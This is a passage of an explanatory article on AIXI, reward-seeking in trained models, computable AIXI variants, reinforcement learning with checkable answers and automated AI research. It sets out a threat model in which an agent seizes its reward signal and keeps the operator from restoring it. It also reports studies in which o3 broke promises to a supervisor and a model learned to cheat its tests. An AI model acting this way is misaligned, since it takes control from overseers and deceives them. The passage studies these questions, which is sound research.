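4. **Some available action gives it control of the signal.** A program that can only submit legal chess moves may have no such action. A robot, or an agent with access to a network, has many more possibilities.
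5. **It gains by making its control last.** Suppose that after each step there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator restores the ordinary signal for good. Interference is then worth about 0.76. If the agent could reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the value would rise to 0.96. The agent has no grudge against the operator, but the operator stands between it and more reward.
6. **It is capable enough to succeed** against people who try to stop it.

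The argument does not depend on what the reward was for, so choosing better rewards would not invalidate it. A penalty for interference would not be enough by itself, because the penalty would also have to arrive through the cable.

Several premises could still be false. An agent that assigned the cable hypothesis a probability of 1/17 would never test it, so the lack of exploration that is a weakness of AIXI elsewhere would protect the operator here. The fourth and sixth premises depend on the system and its surroundings. But for systems that people have trained, most of the dispute is about the first premise.

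### Reward as a cause of behaviour

AIXI chooses each action with a formula that includes reward, whereas in a trained neural network, reward may appear only in the rule that changes the weights. This rule makes the network more likely to repeat actions that led to a high return, but it doesn't require the network to have a concept of reward or to prefer more of it.

Alex Turner made this reply in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes trained models in a related way. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences what it does, and patterns can gain or lose influence through selection. In an example originally from Turner, a robot might grab trash whenever its trash detector responds to something in the center of its view. Training strengthened that pattern because it led to reward,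 but the pattern itself is about trash rather than reward.

A network trained only in world A may likewise learn the habit of pulling R. In world B, it might keep pulling R without reward, while a network that had learned to pursue reward would switch levers. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a level. It learned to run right rather than look for the coin.

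This reply refutes any argument that a system must want reward simply because it was trained with reward. Some trained systems could still pursue reward, because doing so could itself be a pattern that training strengthens. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

### Reward-seeking across one training run

A model that acts out of habit behaves like one that seeks reward as long as the habit is rewarded, so researchers cannot tell the two apart by their good behaviour in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

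They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set described a grader that rewards a certain feature and another authority, such as the user or the developer's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The other set reversed the two. The measure is the difference in how often the copies show the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate when the other authority does}$$

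Using two copies matters because documents about a programming style might make any model use that style more, just by mentioning it. Both sets of documents discuss the same styles, so this effect should largely cancel out.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

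Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

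The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewards completion, but it had done so about as often before it read any documents, so that belief did not make it less honest than usual. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. That is still worrying, because it suggests that the late version's honesty depended on what it thought would earn a reward.

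*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, describes how they checked the measure. They trained three models to favour the user, the grader or the developer's leadership, and the measure identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a second model that had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

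These results are evidence against the view that trained models never pursue reward. In these versions of o3, beliefs about the grader causally affected behaviour, and the effect grew during training. However, the results come from one run, and the trend varied in strength between evaluations. They also provide little evidence about how o3 behaved after safety training. Models sometimes recognise such evaluations as tests, which can distort the measurement.

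The study does not establish why the model follows the grader. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Models with these different motives could behave very differently when no grader is present, or when the grader can no longer affect anything they care about.

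Following a grader is different from taking control of it, just as writing what an examiner likes is different from changing the marks. The experiments bear on the first premise of the argument about the operator and the cable, but they do not test the premises about gaining and keeping control.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that, might spread because it can work across many tasks. Suppose a training run has 10,000 episodes, divided equally between 100 tasks. A trick that works on only one task can earn a reward in at most 100 episodes, while reward-seeking could earn one in all 10,000. If every episode used the same task, the trick could do just as well, and it might be easier to learn.

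*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning competes with behaviours that earn high reward but involve no reasoning about reward. Reward-seeking dominates after training if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. The variety needed grows by a roughly constant factor each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, treats the question more generally. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes numerically which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several models and training pipelines.

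The toy model gives a reason to expect reward-seeking to emerge in varied training, but the o3 study can't confirm this because it compared stages of one run and did not vary the range of tasks. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on few or many kinds of task, with equal computation, and compare their grader gaps. Varied training should also favour arithmetic and careful reading, because they too help with many tasks, so it may make a model more capable without making it more reward-seeking.

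Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against concentrating on reward alone, because several related motivations may be at least as plausible and carry different risks. It describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode. Such a short horizon makes interference less valuable in the example of the operator and the cable. With a discount factor of 0.9, reducing the chance of a repair from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raised the value of interference by 0.20. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same reduction raises it by only 0.04. A model that cares only about a short episode might still cheat within it, but would have much less reason to seek lasting control.

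## Computable versions and systems that have been trained

The experiments on o3 tested a system that OpenAI had trained, whereas AIXI exists only as a formula. Some researchers have simplified AIXI so that a computer can run it, and others have asked how closely trained networks already approximate it.

### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, chooses among agent programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ computing steps per action. Hutter first considered putting the same limits on the environments in AIXI's mixture and then planning by exhaustive search. But that agent's performance would be guaranteed only relative to other agents that search exhaustively, and such agents can be weak. For example, a chess program that searches exhaustively within a reasonable time plays very badly.

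AIXItl instead runs all the agent programs side by side. At each step, every program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it would go on to collect. A bad program could be selected by outputting a huge estimate, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overestimate their true value in AIXI's mixture.

1. Before the first step, AIXItl goes through all strings of a chosen length $l_P$ and keeps those that prove this property for some program. It discards any program longer than $l$ bits.
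2. At each step, it runs every remaining program on the real history. A program that takes longer than $t$ counts as claiming 0.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

Suppose world A has probability 1/3, so that trying R once and then keeping the better lever is worth 0.633. One program recommends L with a claimed value of 0.5, and another recommends R with a claimed value of 0.6. A third recommends R with a claimed value of 1, but this claim is false, so it has no proof and AIXItl excludes the program. Of the two remaining programs, the second has the higher claimed value, so AIXItl follows it and pulls R.

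Hutter proved that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The price is a computing time per action of the order of

$$2^{l} \cdot t$$

because there are about $2^l$ programs to run. If each took a millionth of a second, programs of 40 bits would need almost 13 days per action, and programs of 60 bits more than 36,000 years. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text. The search for proofs takes longer still, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

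AIXItl also passes over a program that acts well but cannot justify a high estimate of its own future reward. The Gödel machine has a similar weakness, because it passes over useful changes that it cannot prove useful. AIXItl selects programs from a fixed list by a fixed rule and, unlike the Gödel machine, never rewrites any code.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version of AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer. It uses context-tree weighting (CTW) to predict percepts and Monte Carlo tree search to plan, which take less computation than the two halves of the AIXI formula they replace. The agent is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW.

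**The model.** A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits of the history. It may look back one bit in some situations and several in others. In the lever example, a tree could check whether the last action was R and then use the rewards that followed earlier pulls of R. After three pulls that all paid 1, the standard estimate that the next will also pay 1 is

$$\frac{3 + \tfrac12}{3 + 1} = 0.875$$

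CTW averages the predictions of every tree up to a chosen depth and gives simpler trees more weight, much as the universal prior does with programs. There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits, and Veness and colleagues set the limit between 32 and 96 bits. The calculation is still fast because the trees share parts. Each new bit changes only about one node per level, so the agent doesn't slow down as its history grows.

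The planner could not search every possible future, even in a small version of Pac-Man, where four steps could unfold in up to about $2 \times 10^{31}$ ways as the program encoded them. Instead, it simulated 500 futures per decision, sampling percepts from the model and favouring actions that had done well or that it had rarely tried. Within each simulated future, it updated the model as if the percepts were real, so it could account for the value of the information an action would bring.

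In the Tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and listening gives −1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, the expected reward for opening the door that seems safe is $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. If listening again gives the same result, the expected reward rises to about 6.7. A good agent therefore listens more than once before opening a door.

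The table shows how much experience and search time the agent needed for near-optimal play. The last column is for a simpler planner, used in place of the tree search, that tries each first action and then acts at random.

| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per step | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
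| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. Planning several steps ahead made a large difference there. In most of the other tasks, an accurate model mattered more.

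These scores are now of historical interest, but they showed that one program could learn mazes, card games and a simplified Pac-Man without being told the rules. In Pac-Man, it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. It did at least as well as two other general learners on every task where Veness and colleagues compared it with them.

The agent differs from AIXI in two main ways. Its trees cannot represent most computable environments, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect them to handle real images or sound. Its planning horizon was also too short to capture the benefits of exploration, so it had to take random actions while learning, whereas AIXI explores exactly as much as its beliefs justify.

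Later versions enlarged the set of models. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) let the tree branch on any logical statement about the history instead of on the latest bits. A user can supply background knowledge as a list of statements that may be relevant, and the agent keeps those that help to predict rewards, including rare rewards. They tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks. Twenty years after AIXI, they still considered it an open problem whether a good practical approximation was possible.

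### Training a network to predict like Solomonoff

A neural network can approximate the mixture without listing any hypotheses. It learns to do this through a form of meta-learning, in which it trains on the outputs of many randomly drawn programs, predicting each output symbol by symbol.

Suppose one program writes only 1s, another writes only 0s, and training draws the first a third of the time. If the network gives the first symbol a probability $p$ of being 1, its average loss on that symbol is

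$$-\tfrac13 \log p - \tfrac23 \log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 1/3$, the Bayesian answer. After the first symbol, the lowest loss comes from predicting with certainty that the same symbol will keep repeating. A fully trained network therefore updates its predictions like a Bayesian while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the heavy computation happens in advance, during training.

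In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a universal machine, so that the training data could in principle come from any program. They proved that the method converges to Solomonoff's predictor given unlimited data, running time and network capacity. In practice, they trained several kinds of network on the output of random programs in a language with seven instructions, and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols.

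Larger networks predicted better. The largest Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) matched CTW on a separate family of sources for which CTW is the optimal predictor. Transformers trained on the random programs also became slightly more accurate on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But Transformers did poorly on sequences four times as long as those in training, and an older type of network did better. A program that generates a pattern can also continue it, so the Transformers had learned something narrower than the programs.

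### Does a language model with planning resemble AIXI?

Genewein and colleagues conjecture that current methods could go quite far towards general machine intelligence, because the two stages of these methods resemble AIXI's two parts. Training a model to predict internet-scale text would supply an approximate universal mixture, and search, agent software or reinforcement learning would supply the planning. Self-AIXI and AIQI strengthen the case, because in them prediction replaces much of AIXI's planning.

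They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Nobody knows how well current agent software plans, or to what extent reinforcement learning teaches a model to decide without explicit search. They also list weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

The implicit prior also differs. AIXI weights an environment by the length of its program, while a language model's training weights a pattern by how often it occurs in the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people write about tasks that matter to them. The difference also means that theorems about the universal prior don't automatically apply to language models.

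**A small average error can include large individual errors.** In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied what happens when training falls slightly short of the ideal. Suppose the excess loss over a whole sequence, averaged over all environments, is only $\eta = 0.01$ bits.

Suppose an environment's output always begins with a string that has probability $2^{-20}$ in the mixture, about one in a million. If coin tosses replace the network's next $N$ predictions after that string, each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but only in one sequence in a million, so $N$ can reach 10,485 before the average loss rises by 0.01. The string always occurs in this environment, so all 10,485 predictions are useless there. If a 20-bit program generates the environment's output, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 20 serious mistakes.

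Li and Teng proved that the extra error can be on the order of $\eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$ for infinitely many environments $\mu$. The average extra error, with environments weighted by their prior, is only on the order of $\eta$. A model can therefore do very well on common tasks and badly on rare ones. More training data from a neglected family of tasks should help, and Li and Teng see this as a reason to generate such data deliberately.

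**Planning adds another source of error**, because the agent's choices determine which predictions it relies on. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that the penalty can then grow to the order of $\kappa\, \eta\, 2^{K(\mu)}$, where $\kappa$ is how many times more often the new policy reaches some situation than the training policy did. If the training policy pulled R in one episode in a thousand and the new policy always pulls it, $\kappa$ is 1,000. The two factors don't always multiply, but they do when the agent's observations reveal the rare environment before the predictions that matter.

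If the training data contain no pulls of R, training does not constrain what the network predicts for R. The network might predict a reward of 1 by accident, and a planner that looks for the highest value would then choose R. AIXI would keep its probability of 1/3 until it had evidence.

Suwandi also bounded the resulting error in value, for returns between 0 and 1:

$$\text{error} \le \delta + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, c\, \eta}$$

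Here $\delta$ is the probability that the new policy enters a situation it reaches more than $c$ times as often as the training policy did. With $\delta = 0.02$, $c = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the error is at most 0.079. In the example with probability 1/3, trying R is worth 0.633 and staying with L is worth 0.5. Errors of 0.079 in opposite directions could reverse that order, so a model this accurate could still lead to the wrong choice.

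Records of other people's behaviour can also mislead an agent when those people knew something the records leave out. Suppose the previous operators knew which world they were in, and pulled R in world A and L in world B. In their records, R always gives a reward of 1. A network could predict those records perfectly and still lead an agent in world B to pull R. More records of the same kind would not correct this mistake, but the agent could discover it by pulling R once and seeing the result.

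### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Developers increasingly train language models on the results of the models' own attempts. In one such method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer. The usual rule, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states it, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces the method through OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. It also lists proof checkers and tests of program code as sources of reward.

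In a common form of the method, the model attempts each problem several times. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. This is policy improvement because the procedure for adjusting the model stays fixed.

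If all eight attempts fail, each one's score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new kinds of reasoning therefore provide no training signal.

This has led researchers to dispute whether such training teaches anything new. They often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models could already produce the reasoning of the trained models, and that the range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular algorithms performed similarly. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

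Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, then after training solve the first 90 per cent of the time and the second never.

| Model | Average success, one attempt | Average success, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 99.4% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

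*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes this reversal to problems that the base model solves unreliably. Training commits the model to one approach and can remove others that sometimes worked.

Most users want an answer on the first attempt, which makes the finding less damaging than it may sound. Strengthening an old ability is also harder to distinguish from adding a new one than the dispute suggests. If a base model finds a certain proof once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost never produce it. Raising that chance to one half would in practice add a new ability, even though the base model could in principle produce the proof.

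*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can let a model solve problems beyond the base model's limit. It tests whether problems that the base model could not solve within a large number of attempts become solvable within the same number. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes the middle position that training adds a few decisions the base model would not make. It compares several explanations by intervening on one base model as it works on hard competition problems.

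**Self-generated tasks** can provide such a sequence, and they reduce the need for human data. Genewein and colleagues cite DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a very large set of automatically generated games with simple rules. A model can also spend extra computing time on a question and then train on the improved answer, much as AlphaZero learns from its own search.

Errors can accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Genewein and colleagues report evidence that doing this naively leads to a plateau or even to deterioration. A reliable checker helps by removing wrong answers before they become training data. Ren and colleagues distinguish signals that come from the model itself, such as its own judgement of an answer, from experience of an external environment. A model that relies on its own judgement may repeat a mistake indefinitely, whereas a proof checker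 or the result of a game can reveal the mistake.

### Experience or human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data was approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and programming. A system that imitates people has difficulty going beyond what they already know. Silver and Sutton expected agents to learn mostly from their own continuing experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of people's prior judgement of an answer. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

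Sutton presented a more radical design, OaK, in the same year. The name stands for options and knowledge. An option is a learned way of behaving with a condition for when to stop. The agent would repeat five steps: find a useful feature of its experience, set itself the subtask of reaching that feature, learn an option for doing so, learn to predict what the option leads to, and plan with those predictions. Every part would keep learning while the agent was in use, and each weight would have its own learned step size. Learning the step sizes changes the learning rule itself, though within a procedure that people have written. Oak Lab, whose name recalls the design, followed in July 2026.

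The opposing view is that a trained system's abilities come mostly from pretraining on human writing, and that reinforcement learning mainly selects among them. The best evidence for this view is the pass@k results, together with the fact that reinforcement learning gets no signal when every attempt fails. A program that started by producing random text would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost no successes to reinforce.

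AlphaZero shows that human examples are not always necessary, but Go has exact rules and every game ends in a result. AlphaProof had a perfect checker and still started from human proofs. For the wider world, the evidence suggests that human data and interaction depend on each other, because human data makes the first successes likely enough to learn from, and interaction corrects errors that the data cannot reveal, such as a wrong estimate of the reward for R in world B.

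Training is shifting towards learning from interaction. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as general pretraining, or more. This doesn't show which stage contributes more to a model's final abilities. Most models' weights also stop changing once training ends, so these models remain far from the continual learner that Sutton describes.

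### How close the loop is to closing

Automated AI research would combine these methods. A model that learned from checkable tasks would help design and train its successor. Genewein and colleagues think weak versions of this loop already exist, such as AI systems that tune training settings, help design chips or, like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, find faster algorithms for multiplying matrices.

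AI systems have also completed large software projects. Genewein and colleagues cite one run that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another run found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted patches for them.

These results are strong evidence that models can do much of the programming in AI research, but weaker evidence that they can carry out whole research projects, which also involve deciding what is worth trying and whether a result means what it seems to.

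Patel (2026) interviewed researchers for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and they disagreed mainly about what might hold back the self-improvement loop. Patel asked them for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036.

- Beren Millidge of Zyphra suggested that models might excel at everything people turn into a benchmark or training environment, yet fail to carry those skills over to the real world. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.
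- John Schulman of Thinking Machines agreed that this could happen and pointed to bottlenecks. Models still have worse judgement than people in some areas and can't always check their own work, so a model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher a hundred times as productive.
- Charlie O'Neill of Baseten asked how far the present combination of Transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best possible learner. If the combination is close to its limit, even a vast number of automated researchers might find little left to improve.

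By Schulman's reasoning, if writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding a hundred times faster, the whole project becomes just under twice as fast. Further gains depend on the other half. Genewein and colleagues add that even a purely digital researcher has to wait for large experiments to finish.

They also break their estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power into three factors: about 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from more investment and 3 from better algorithms. Automated research would most directly affect algorithms. If it achieved two years of algorithmic progress in one, that factor would rise from 3 to 9 and the total from about 11 to about 34. Growth would be much faster, but it would keep accelerating indefinitely only if each improvement sped up the next.

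The cases so far differ in what changes and in what people still do.

| Case | Kind of self-improvement | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW | Learning under a fixed rule | Write the whole program and set its limits |
| A trained predictor adapting to its context | Learning under a fixed rule, which training produced | Choose the data, network and training method |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Policy improvement | Choose the problems, checker and training algorithm |
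| Self-generated tasks | Policy improvement | Design the task generator and decide what counts as success |
| OaK, as designed | Policy improvement and changes to the learning rule | Write the procedure that makes those changes |
| AI-assisted AI research | Changes to learning rules and to the code of successors | Set goals, allocate computing power, judge results and decide what to release |

Using AI to research the next AI system comes closest to rewriting a whole program, because the research can in principle change any part of that system. Unlike the Gödel machine, the model doing the research usually leaves itself unchanged, and people approve the result without a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine automated that approval with a benchmark, but only for changes to the code around a fixed model.

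Judging results may be the hardest of these steps to hand over. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, in which a rapid loop needs feedback that is equally rapid, covers general intelligence, works beyond human ability and keeps the system safe. Checkers provide such feedback only for tasks they can check.

Whether the loop would accelerate depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. If the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop and research speed then doubles with each generation, all the later generations together would take only another 12 months. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the last, every one takes 12 months and progress stays steady. Genewein and colleagues list harder research as a possible bottleneck, and say there is no historical precedent from which to estimate how these two trends would combine.
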